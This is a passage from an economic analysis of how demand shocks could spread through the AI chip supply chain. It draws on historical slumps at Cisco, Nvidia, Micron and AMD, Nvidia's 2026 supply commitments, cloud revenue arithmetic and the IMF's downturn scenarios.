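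The ratio multiplies along a chain if each company sees only the orders of its immediate customer, so two links with a ratio of 5 give a combined ratio of 25. If the customer at the end of the chain shares its sales with everyone, the lead times add up instead, and the formula with *L* = 8 and *p* = 4 gives 13. Sharing information greatly reduces the effect but cannot remove it. C. C. Wei's talks with cloud companies are an informal version of this, since they let TSMC see the demand behind Nvidia's orders.

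These numbers are a poor forecast for AI chips. The model lets companies return unwanted stock for free, which Nvidia's suppliers do not allow, and it uses past sales alone, while chip makers also look at contracts, construction plans and customers' finances. In this model, the effect is smaller when demand is correlated from one period to the next. With a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the ratio for four quarters falls from 5 to about 3.4. Lee and colleagues get a different result because the company in their model knows how demand behaves, while the company here relies on a simple average. Growth increases the effect, because a company that has to estimate a trend as well as a level, as anyone forecasting AI demand must, will revise its forecasts more.

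### Evidence from other industries

Data on American companies show much smaller effects. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the goods flowing into each industry with its sales. Wholesalers' purchases varied more than their sales, but this was not generally true of retailers or most manufacturers. Industries with strongly seasonal sales tended to buy or make goods more evenly than they sold them, for example by making Christmas goods well in advance, while industries without seasonal sales tended to amplify the swings in demand.

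Industry totals can hide how much individual firms' orders vary, because one company's large order may coincide with another's small one. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, therefore studied 4,689 public companies from 1974 to 2008. About 65% of them amplified swings in demand. On average, the variability of orders exceeded that of sales by 15.8% of the variability in demand, and the median was 6.7%. By comparison, the formula gives an increase of 400% when the lead time and the averaging period are both four quarters. The average effect was a third smaller in the later years than in the first two decades, probably partly because of better information and shorter lead times.

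In Bray and Mendelson's model, companies amplify changes in demand when having the wrong level of stock costs them more than changing production, and smooth them when changing production costs more. Foundries and memory makers lose a lot of money when machines stand idle, so they have good reason to keep production steady and may build up stock or cut prices when demand weakens. However, demand for AI computing is not strongly seasonal and lead times are most of a year, and both make amplification more likely than in the average industry.

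Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2015), in *Networks and the Macroeconomy*, traced which way shocks move through 392 American industries. In theory, a fall in demand should move up the supply chain, because firms that sell less also buy less from their suppliers. A fall in productivity should move down it, because firms that produce less efficiently charge their customers more. In an example from VoxEU's *Networks and macroeconomic shocks*, lower government spending on cars hurts tyre makers, and a productivity problem at tyre makers hurts car makers.

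When imports from China took business from American manufacturers, the damage spread mainly to their suppliers. A typical rise in these imports directly reduced an industry's growth in value added by 3.46% over ten years. With the effect on suppliers included, the reduction was 22.1%, about 6.4 times as much. The effects of federal spending cuts also spread mainly to suppliers.

That multiple adds up losses across many industries, so it does not mean that each supplier shrinks 6.4 times as much as its customer. In their model, firms spend a fixed share of their revenue on each input, so a supplier with a single customer would lose the same percentage of its sales as that customer. In the illustrative chain from users to foundries, if users cut their spending from $100 to $90, the lab, cloud company, chip designer and suppliers each lose 10% of their sales, and their combined sales fall by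 about $19.55. Any larger percentage fall at the chip maker has to come from investment in equipment, which the model leaves out, or from orders that companies place long before they need them.

*The Bullwhip* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for production delays. In its theory, a supplier whose product takes three quarters to reach the final customer has to base today's production on the demand it expects three quarters from now. If a fall in demand fades steadily, distant suppliers have little reason to react, and the shock weakens as it moves up the chain. But if a small fall signals a larger one ahead, distant suppliers react more than nearby ones. *The Bullwhip* estimates that shocks which build before they fade account for about 75% of the volatility in American manufacturing supply chains, ranging from 26% for suppliers to sugar and confectionery makers to almost 100% for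 suppliers of navigation and measuring instruments. Models without production delays understated the volatility caused by demand by about 22%.

So far, each strong quarter of AI demand has led companies to expect a stronger one. If a slowdown worked the same way, with each weak quarter leading companies to expect a weaker one, the firms that plan furthest ahead would cut the most. A memory maker planning a factory for 2029 has more reason to cancel it after a small fall in AI spending that it expects to deepen than after a large fall that it expects to end within months.

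## What happened when demand fell before

Demand for computing hardware has fallen suddenly several times since 2000. In five of the cases below, companies took losses on goods they could not sell or expected to sell below cost. In two milder cases, cloud companies paused their buying while their customers' use of computing kept growing.

### Cisco and the telecom collapse

Cisco makes the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. In the late 1990s investors lent freely to new phone and internet companies, which spent the money on networks. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and over the next year many of these companies ran out of money.

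In November 2000 Cisco's orders were still more than 70% higher than a year earlier, but within several months they were 30% lower, as Cisco (2001) told investors in May. John Chambers, the chief executive, said it might be "the fastest deceleration any company of our size has ever experienced".

Cisco's sales peaked at $6.75 billion in the quarter to January 2001. They fell 30% in the next quarter, its first quarterly decline in 11 years as a public company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slide Results in $2.69-Billion Loss*. Sales reached a low of $4.3 billion in the quarter to July. In April 2001 Cisco still expected its part of the industry to grow 30–50% a year in the long term (Cisco 2001). Its quarterly sales did not pass the old peak until the quarter to April 2006, when they reached $7.3 billion with some help from a large acquisition (Comms Business' *Cisco Sales &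 Profits Rise*).

Cisco had prepared for much higher sales. Demand had beaten its forecasts for most of 2000 and some parts were scarce, so it built up stock, signed longer purchase commitments and helped suppliers pay for their own inventory. Cisco's inventory doubled to about $2.5 billion in the six months to January 2001. In its report for the quarter ending that month, Cisco (2001) warned that customers facing long waits might place the same order through several sales channels. Such duplicate orders are one cause of the bullwhip effect.

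In the next quarter Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for excess inventory and purchase commitments, almost as much as its total cost of sales in the peak quarter. Its gross margin fell from 62% to 7%. According to its annual report, by July 2001 Cisco had settled supplier orders for about $200 million, 61% of the $329 million it had set aside for them. It had used only $49 million of the written-off stock.

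Cisco had also lent its customers money, which they could spend on installation and running costs as well as on Cisco's products. At the end of July 2001 it had promised another $1.9 billion of loans, equal to 9% of the year's sales. Customers owed it $1.55 billion on leases, but it deducted 58% of that in its accounts for reserves and unearned income, up from 15% a year earlier. The value of its shares in other companies fell from $6.2 billion to $1.5 billion over the year, even though it bought more shares.

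Cisco had $18.5 billion of cash and investments, so it could absorb these losses. Its rival Lucent had much less cash and had promised customers about $8 billion of credit, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. One of its borrowers, the carrier Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million.

Internet use did not fall during this period. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that American internet traffic kept roughly doubling every year. But carriers had built far more capacity than the traffic needed, and buyers could buy equipment cheaply from carriers that failed.

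### Nvidia and the cryptocurrency slumps

Until 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running calculations on graphics cards, a process called mining. When the price rose, mining became more profitable and miners bought more cards. The price peaked in January 2018. Nvidia's sales of products designed for miners then fell from $289 million in the quarter ending in April to $18 million in the next.

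The larger loss came later, because many miners had bought ordinary gaming cards from shops and Nvidia could not tell how many of its cards had gone to them. Once the miners stopped buying, shops had too many cards. Nvidia held back shipments of its mid-range cards while shops cleared their stock, and its gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $954 million in the quarter to January 2019. Nvidia took inventory charges of about $185 million over the two quarters. In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had failed to disclose how much mining had contributed to its gaming growth in 2017.

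Chips were scarce during the pandemic, and by January 2022 Nvidia had made much larger supply commitments, totalling about $9 billion, or 3.4 quarters of its cost of sales. Then consumers bought fewer computers, cryptocurrency prices fell, and in September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 57% in two quarters, from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion. Over the fiscal year, the company set aside $2.17 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations, some of it for data-centre chips intended for China.

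Nvidia's gaming revenue took three years to pass its old peak, but its total revenue took only 15 months because demand for AI chips surged in 2023.

### Memory makers cut prices and investment together

Memory chips from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so when customers want fewer of them, prices fall until the makers produce less. Computer and phone makers stocked up on memory during the pandemic. When their sales weakened in 2022, they used up that stock before ordering more, and cloud companies later did the same.

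Micron's revenue fell 57% in three quarters, from $8.64 billion in the quarter to early June 2022 to $3.69 billion in the quarter to early March 2023. Most of the decline came from lower prices. Over the fiscal year, Micron's revenue and prices for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, both fell by about half. The company wrote down its inventory by $1.8 billion because it expected to sell the chips for less than they had cost to make. Cisco's charge, by contrast, covered parts that it did not expect to use at any price.

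Micron cut production by about 30% in stages and reduced capital spending from about $12 billion to $7 billion. SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Samsung did not cut production until April 2023, when its chip business was heading for its first loss since 2009, and it kept capital spending roughly level.

These cuts quickly reduced sales at the companies that make machines for memory factories. Revenue at Lam Research, which relies heavily on memory makers, fell 39% between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, though American limits on exports to China contributed. Micron's revenue did not pass its 2022 peak until November 2024, when sales of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips were growing fast.

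### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, so that it could keep selling to China under American export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence for those sales. The rule took effect with no grace period for selling existing stock.

In that quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips before the rule, then took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations after it (Nvidia, 2025). The charge was smaller than the $5.5 billion Nvidia had first expected because it could reuse some of the materials. Nvidia could no longer fill its orders for the chips and lost another $2.5 billion of planned sales. Converge Digest reported that the company expected to lose a further $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

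By a rough calculation, the $4.5 billion charge covered a little over two quarters of H20 supply. Nvidia had planned to sell about $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter, which would have cost about $2.0 billion to make at the 71.3% gross margin it would have reported without the charge. The H20 probably had a lower margin than Nvidia's other chips, in which case the charge covered fewer quarters. Either way, Nvidia wrote off about as much supply as its suppliers' lead times had required it to order.

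Colette Kress told analysts in May that the H20 had no market outside China (AllMind's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). But Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China the next quarter, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge. H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift.

Nvidia's total revenue still grew because other customers were waiting for its newer chips. It rose from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the charge to $46.7 billion and then $57.0 billion in the next two quarters, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*.

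### When cloud companies paused

Cloud companies bought heavily in 2017 and 2018 and then slowed down. Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell 20%, from $792 million in the quarter to October 2018 to $634 million in the quarter to April 2019. It passed its October 2018 level in the quarter to January 2020. Meanwhile, AWS revenue grew 47% in 2018 and 37% in 2019.

This pause probably happened because cloud companies had bought machines ahead of their needs and spent several quarters filling them. The accelerator principle alone does not explain it. Suppose AWS's fleet of machines grew in line with its revenue, and AWS replaced 20% of the fleet each year. For every 100 machines it had at the start of 2018, it would have bought 67 that year and 84 in 2019, so its purchases should have risen by about a quarter.

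The principle fits the next pause better. Businesses began to economise on cloud services in 2022, and AWS's growth slowed from 29% that year to 13% in 2023. By the same calculation, purchases should have fallen 13%. AMD's data-centre revenue fell 22% between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, from $1.66 billion to $1.30 billion, as some cloud customers used up their stock of processors. Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell 6%, and Kress said some cloud companies had paused to reconsider their building plans. Meta had planned to spend $34–39 billion on capex in 2023 but spent about $28 billion.

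AMD's data-centre revenue passed its old peak within a year, and Nvidia's did so within two quarters. The table compares all the cases, with recovery time counted from the peak quarter to the first quarter above that peak.

| Case | Trigger | Delay before sales fell | Fall in quarterly sales | Inventory charge | Time to pass the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2001 | Carriers ran out of money | About a year after technology shares peaked | 36% | $2.25 billion | 5¼ years |
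| Nvidia's gaming business, 2018–19 | Mining became less profitable | About 10 months after Ethereum's price peaked | 47% | About $0.2 billion | 2¼ years |
| Nvidia's gaming business, 2022 | Weaker computer sales and the end of mining | About 6 months after cryptocurrency prices peaked | 57% | $2.2 billion, including some data-centre chips | 3 years |
| Micron, 2022–23 | Customers used up their stocks | 3–6 months after computer sales weakened | 57% | $1.8 billion | 2½ years |
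| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | US export rule | None | Almost all | $4.5 billion | Not recovered |
| Nvidia's data-centre business, 2019 pause | Cloud companies had bought ahead | Use kept growing | 20% | None reported separately | 1¼ years |
| AMD's data-centre business, 2023 pause | Cloud growth slowed | Use kept growing | 22% | None reported separately | 1 year |

### Buyers and contracts in 2026

The length of these slumps seems to have depended largely on whether the buyers could still pay. Many of Cisco's customers went bankrupt, and its sales took more than five years to recover. In 2019 and 2023 the cloud companies were very profitable, and their demand recovered within about a year. Seven cases are too few to prove this, and overbuilt networks also help explain why Cisco's slump lasted so long.

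On this reading, Nvidia has both kinds of customer in 2026. Hyperscalers, which provided 56% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter, resemble the solvent buyers of 2019, although they now rely more on bonds and new shares to pay for their equipment. The rest of that revenue came from a group that includes neoclouds, which borrow to buy chips much as telecom carriers borrowed to build networks. If AI spending fell, hyperscalers could pause their purchases, and some customers in the second group could default.

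The AI labs' minimum payments give today's cloud companies some protection that the carriers lacked, but those payments do not require the cloud companies to keep buying chips. Orders also did not protect Nvidia when it could not deliver the H20, and a customer that could not pay would leave it with similar unsold stock.

Nvidia sells to far fewer customers than Cisco did. Four direct customers accounted for 65% of the money Nvidia was owed in October 2025, according to Game Industry Library (2025), though some are probably server makers that supply several cloud companies. With so few buyers, Nvidia can more easily check whether orders reflect real plans. Cisco sold partly through distributors, who could place duplicate orders and return unsold goods. But if one large customer changed its plans, Nvidia would lose a much larger share of its sales than Cisco would have.

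Nvidia's customers are also taking longer to pay, as Cisco's did just before the collapse. Cisco waited an average of 47 days for payment in January 2001, up from 37 six months earlier. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that Nvidia's average rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter, and attributes the increase to longer terms on large agreements with certain financially strong customers. Cisco attributed part of its increase to conditions in several markets. Because the two companies gave different explanations, the similarity is a weak warning at most.

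Cisco promised loans to its customers, while Nvidia guarantees neoclouds a minimum income and takes a share of the rent above that level. "We're not making loans," Kress told investors in August 2026, according to Fortune. Including the Ohio guarantee it signed that month, Nvidia's support for customers and partners came to about $190 billion, or 41% of a year's revenue at the October quarter's rate, compared with 9% for Cisco's loan promises. Much of Nvidia's exposure begins in 2028 or later and lasts up to 20 years, so the annual risk is much smaller than that comparison suggests.

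### Supply commitments

Supply commitments have changed the most. Nvidia had 3.4 quarters of supply on order in January 2022 and 13.4 quarters in October 2026. In the year after January 2022, it took a $2.17 billion charge, equal to about 19% of the commitments and inventory it had at the start. Its October 2026 commitments and July inventory together came to about $420 billion. A charge of the same percentage would be $79 billion, slightly more than its operating income for the October quarter.

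That figure could easily be too high, because Nvidia has years to postpone some deliveries and can probably use the memory in several generations of chips. A gaming card or an H20 has fewer alternative uses than memory does. Cisco's settlements also suggest that suppliers will accept less than the full price of a cancelled order.

Nvidia's 2022 decline could understate the effect of a slump in AI spending. Its data-centre sales were still growing that year as its gaming sales fell, so its total revenue dropped by only 28%. Data centres now provide 93% of its revenue, so a slump in AI spending would hit nearly everything it sells.

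The long agreements also change who would lose money in another memory slump. In 2022 and 2023, memory makers took the losses when prices fell. If their contracts with Nvidia set prices as well as volumes, Nvidia would have to keep paying the agreed prices while its rivals bought memory more cheaply on the open market. Memory makers would still lose income on memory sold outside those contracts.

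Nvidia is less exposed than it was to a rule like the one that stopped H20 sales to China. The H20 brought in about 10% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter the rule was introduced. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of older AI chips to China under licence, about 2% of revenue, and it has since stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecasts (AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*). Rules affecting sales to other countries would matter much more.

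If AI spending fell generally, it would be hard for Nvidia to recover as quickly as it did in 2023 and 2025. AI chips replaced lost gaming sales in 2023, and buyers in the rest of the world more than replaced lost sales to China in 2025. Both times, a larger market was growing. Nvidia has no other business comparable in size to AI chips. Gaming and all its other products outside the data centre brought in only $8.2 billion in the October quarter.

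## Whether current demand supports current chip orders

Cloud companies will keep ordering chips if the ones they already own earn enough money. Whether they do depends on how much revenue a year's purchases must bring in and whether AI use is growing fast enough to generate it.

### What a year of spending has to earn

The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Suppose they all divide the money as Alphabet did in the third quarter, with 65% going on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. That gives about $475 billion of equipment and $255 billion of buildings. If the equipment lasts six years and the buildings last twenty, the yearly depreciation is

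475 / 6 + 255 / 20 ≈ $92 billion

The owners also want a return on their money. The yearly payment that recovers a purchase price over *n* years, with a return of *r*, is

yearly payment = price × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a 10% return, the equipment has to earn about $109 billion a year and the buildings $30 billion, or $139 billion together.

Power is a small part of the yearly cost. In August 2025 Jensen Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at $50–60 billion, so $730 billion would buy roughly 13 gigawatts. Running them at full load all year would use about $9 billion of electricity, assuming a price of $80 per megawatt-hour. If staff, repairs and insurance cost another 3% of the purchase price each year, they add $22 billion and bring the total to about $170 billion a year.

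The answer depends heavily on how long the servers last:

| Life of servers | Depreciation | Depreciation plus a 10% return | Revenue needed, with running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $171 billion | $221 billion | $252 billion |
| 4 years | $131 billion | $180 billion | $211 billion |
| 6 years | $92 billion | $139 billion | $170 billion |
| 8 years | $72 billion | $119 billion | $150 billion |

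Accepting a 6% return instead of 10% would lower the six-year figure to $150 billion. Running costs could also be much higher, because ordinary cloud services need many more engineers and salespeople than a company that rents whole buildings of chips to one lab. If running costs took 30% of revenue, the six-year figure would rise to $212 billion.

Each further year of spending requires additional revenue. If the four companies spent $730 billion every year, they would need about $1 trillion in yearly revenue from this equipment by the sixth year.

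An older version of this calculation became known as the "$600 billion question". In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, doubled Nvidia's annual sales to cover the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled the result again to give the chips' users a profit margin. He compared the total with one year of AI revenue, although chips earn money for several years.

### Revenue so far

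Measuring only what cloud companies receive avoids counting the labs' payments to them twice.

Chittum reported that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Azure's grew 48%. AWS grew 37% in the second quarter (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*), and the table assumes it kept growing at that rate. Microsoft does not publish Azure's quarterly revenue, so the figure here is estimated from its annual total.

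| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Growth in a year | Increase in quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $33.0 billion | 37% | $12.2 billion |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | Over 100% | At least $15.2 billion |
| Azure | About $24 billion | 48% | About $11.5 billion |
| Total | About $72 billion | | About $39 billion |

The three businesses were therefore taking in about $156 billion a year more than they had twelve months earlier. Excluding Meta and the 35% of Amazon's capex that goes to its other businesses, 2026 spending comes to about $513 billion. At the six-year rates above, that equipment needs $120 billion of new yearly revenue, or $149 billion if running costs take 30% of revenue. Another $156 billion increase would cover either amount. If the servers lasted only four years and running costs were high, the requirement would be $190 billion, and the same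 increase would fall short.

This comparison has errors in both directions. Some of the growth came from ordinary cloud services, and some of Google's growth came from selling TPU systems rather than renting them out. But the capex also pays for machines that run search and Copilot, and the table leaves out what those products earn.

Revenue from end users gives weaker support for current chip orders. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, and OpenAI was taking in more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. If both spent 58% of that on computing, as Anthropic did, they would pay their suppliers about $51 billion a year. That is 30% of the $170 billion needed to support one year of the four companies' capex. OpenAI has surely grown since, but even if it now earned as much as Anthropic, the share would be only 46%. The rest has to come from other cloud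 customers, the hyperscalers' own products and the labs' investors.

The revenue needed also rises with next year's spending plans. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald expects, the three cloud businesses would need to add $164–204 billion of yearly revenue to pay for their part, compared with the $156 billion they have just added. Amazon's forecast of 40% growth would add about $72 billion to AWS's yearly revenue, more than the $46–57 billion needed for its share of the larger budget.

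Nvidia forecasts growth of 75%, which implies data-centre sales of around $690 billion in fiscal 2028. If its products remain about 64% of the cost of a data centre, as Huang's estimate implies, customers would spend nearly $1.1 trillion on data centres that use them. Those data centres would need about $250 billion of new revenue a year, part of which would come from neoclouds and companies that run their own AI.

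### Signs of strong demand

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told a podcast in October that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and "a good chunk" of it for 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. He was referring to large blocks of capacity, and AWS reserves some for customers who rent by the hour. Even so, software engineers discussing his remarks described trouble renting ordinary AWS machines at short notice and similar shortages at other providers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). These are anecdotes, but they come from customers other than the large AI labs.

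Jassy's figures overlap with the evidence from the labs' contracts because OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 43% of AWS's backlog. If either lab could not pay, some of the capacity sold for 2028 would become available for sale again.

They also guarantee little to chip makers. Like Microsoft, AWS buys servers only a few months ahead and can skip any it turns out not to need, according to Jassy's remarks quoted in 叶's *远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空，连2028年的算力都快没了*. AWS could therefore be sold out into 2028 without having ordered most of the chips it would use that year. In July, rising prices for memory and other components added $20 billion to Amazon's 2026 budget, so some of the extra spending bought no extra computing.

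Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, repeated the company's forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 at an investor conference on 1 December, after Huang had returned to the company. She said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026)). The forecast relies largely on what customers say they plan to buy, so it adds little independent support for the hyperscalers' optimism.

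Customers are at least putting new chips into use quickly. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, took. Faster deployment lets the systems generate revenue sooner and leaves fewer unused chips in stock.

Rental prices for older chips are more independent evidence of demand, because the customers paying them can choose their supplier. In mid-October, the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour, according to an index of neocloud transactions. Advertised prices were higher but came from only 36 listings, according to EconoTimes.

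The transaction price would be enough to pay for an H100 over four years. Suppose that each chip cost $40,000 with its share of the server and network, that power, space and upkeep cost $4,000 a year, and that customers rent it 80% of the time. To earn 10%, the owner needs an average rent of

| Life of the chip | Rent needed per hour |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.87 |
| 4 years | $2.37 |
| 6 years | $1.88 |

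An H100 that still rents for $2.74 an hour after several years in service supports the longer useful lives that hyperscalers assume, rather than the two to three years that Michael Burry proposed. But this support holds only for a period of shortage, and an owner who paid more in 2023 would need a higher rent.

Prices for newer chips swing too much to show a trend. Based on changes reported by EconoTimes, the B300's premium over the B200 fell from about 27% to 14% in one week of late November. Those are implied prices, calculated differently from the H100 index, so the two are not comparable.

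Cloud revenue growth also shows that companies are turning backlog into sales, though only as they deliver capacity. Second Order describes the delivery of finished capacity as the main bottleneck in Anthropic's cloud contracts. For example, payments on a $40 billion chip lease involving SpaceX begin only on delivery in 2027.

### Signs of weaker demand

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but two growth rates are far too few to project from. If the growth rate kept falling by the same proportion each quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, well below the average of $117 billion a year that the company has committed to spend from late 2027 to 2030. If growth stayed at 47% a quarter, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

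The shift towards cheaper models makes it less likely that demand will support current chip orders. Spending on large models grew only 8% in November, although token use grew much faster. At that pace, spending would still rise about 150% in a year, which would be more than enough for the cloud companies. The margin would be much smaller if growth kept slowing, because cloud companies set their 2026 budgets when spending was growing faster.

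Some new data centres have few customers. Naver, South Korea's biggest internet company, is building a 200-megawatt site with Nvidia's chips and money from the investment firm Brookfield. By mid-November it had signed one customer, for about 20 megawatts, according to Second Order. A shortage of power can also leave chips unused. AWS was short of electricity and had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips waiting in warehouses, according to an October report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia counts those chips as sales, although AWS earns nothing from them while they are in storage.

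The more basic doubt is whether businesses that buy AI gain enough from it to keep paying. In the 2026 Global CEO Survey by the accounting firm PwC, 56% of chief executives said AI had neither raised their companies' revenue nor lowered their costs. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise their companies' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

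These surveys are a poor measure of demand for chips. They count every company equally, but 11,900 large customers provide about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue. If those customers gain a lot from AI, the other companies' results hardly matter to Nvidia for now. The surveys also cover a period when many companies had only begun to use agents. The surveys' results matter more for growth after 2026, when AI companies will need to sell to businesses that have so far gained little from AI.

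The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, about 3.6% of its GDP each year (凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026)). At the rates used above, the equipment in service at the end of that period would have to generate roughly $2 trillion of revenue a year, which gives an idea of how much businesses would have to gain from using AI.

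Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade (*The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, 2026). After six years that would be about 3% of world output, or $3.6 trillion. The owners of American data centres would need to collect more than half of that gain. They could collect a smaller share if some of their revenue came from money now spent on software, advertising or wages, but then other businesses or workers would lose that income.

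### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November 2026, even though Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. The company earned $65.3 billion in the quarter. Its board had approved another $150 billion of share buybacks in September (Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026)).

During the IMF's October meetings, concern about borrowing costs and the profitability of AI labs pushed down chip shares and the bonds of companies such as CoreWeave, 凤凰网 reported. Two weeks later, Alphabet fell almost 13% in its worst trading day ever, losing $500 billion of value. Google Cloud did very well, but search revenue grew only 12%, after 17% and 19% in the two previous quarters, and some investors feared that AI was taking users away from search. Amazon fell about 7% after its results,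 while Microsoft rose about 4%. On those days investors were reacting less to weak demand for AI than to its cost and to weakness in the businesses that pay for it.

Revenue and share prices also refer to different periods. Nvidia's October revenue came from orders that customers had mostly placed months before, whereas a share price depends on profits over many years. A simple formula for the value of a company whose cash flow grows steadily is

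value = next year's cash flow / (*r* − *g*)

where *r* is the return that investors demand and *g* is long-run growth. With *r* at 9% and *g* at 5%, the company is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. If investors demand 10.3% instead, the value falls by a quarter, although nobody has changed their forecast of orders. Cutting long-run growth from 5% to 3.7% has the same effect. A fall of this size is therefore compatible with another record year of chip sales.

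Past sell-offs have a mixed record of predicting lower sales. Technology shares peaked about a year before Cisco's sales collapsed, but investors who sold Nvidia after DeepSeek's release in January 2025 were wrong about its orders for at least seven quarters.

Falling share prices can still reduce orders by making it harder for companies to raise money. Two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock-market listings in October, blaming volatile markets. If Meta's share price fell by a quarter, the company would have to issue a third more shares to raise the $60 billion it planned. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, argued that the largest cloud companies entered this cycle with plenty of cash. That cash mainly protects those companies' own orders, and their free cash flow has since fallen sharply. Neoclouds depend on the bond market and would have to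 cut their orders first.

### The IMF's scenarios for a downturn

The IMF forecasts global growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The forecast has improved slightly since July, largely because of investment in AI infrastructure (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That need not mean fewer chips, since Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth would also be a slowdown from 103%.

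For its October 2026 meetings, the IMF worked out three other paths for AI, according to 凤凰网's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. It did not say how likely each one was.

| Scenario | What happens to AI | Result for the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity boom | Businesses adopt it widely and become more productive | Strong growth with inflation under control |
| Supply bottleneck | It works, but chip makers and other suppliers cannot keep up | Higher inflation and interest rates and slower growth at first, with the gains arriving later |
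| Bust | It disappoints, or AI companies earn far less than expected | American investment and Asian exports fall, shares plunge, the dollar weakens, and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower |

Chip makers would probably sell everything they could make in the bottleneck scenario, but higher interest rates would reduce how much neoclouds could borrow to buy chips. In the bust scenario, chip makers would lose orders from almost every kind of customer. Georgieva named disappointing revenue at AI developers, a serious incident with an advanced model and a large cyberattack as possible triggers. She also pointed to rising debt. Hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds has grown from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Investors around the world hold AI assets, so losses could spread far beyond the United States.

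The bust is much worse than the scenario the IMF published a year earlier, in October 2025. In that scenario, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit reduced global growth by 0.4% (the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026)). AI spending has since become a bigger part of the economy, but the two scenarios also start from different assumptions, so the difference between them does not measure how much the risk has grown.

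The IMF's figures do not translate directly into a forecast of chip sales. A loss of 1.3% of world output would be about $1.7 trillion in 2028. Even if the four largest hyperscalers had planned to spend $1 trillion that year and cancelled all of it, the direct loss would be only about 0.8% of world output. Most of the rest would have to come from lower investment by other companies and lower spending by households as their shares fall. A loss this large could therefore follow either a collapse in chip orders or a smaller cut combined with a severe fall in the stock market.

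A downturn would probably appear early in South Korea's trade figures, because two of the three main HBM makers are based there. The country publishes these figures every month, so a fall in memory shipments could appear weeks before Nvidia next reported its results. In September 2026, South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher than a year before.
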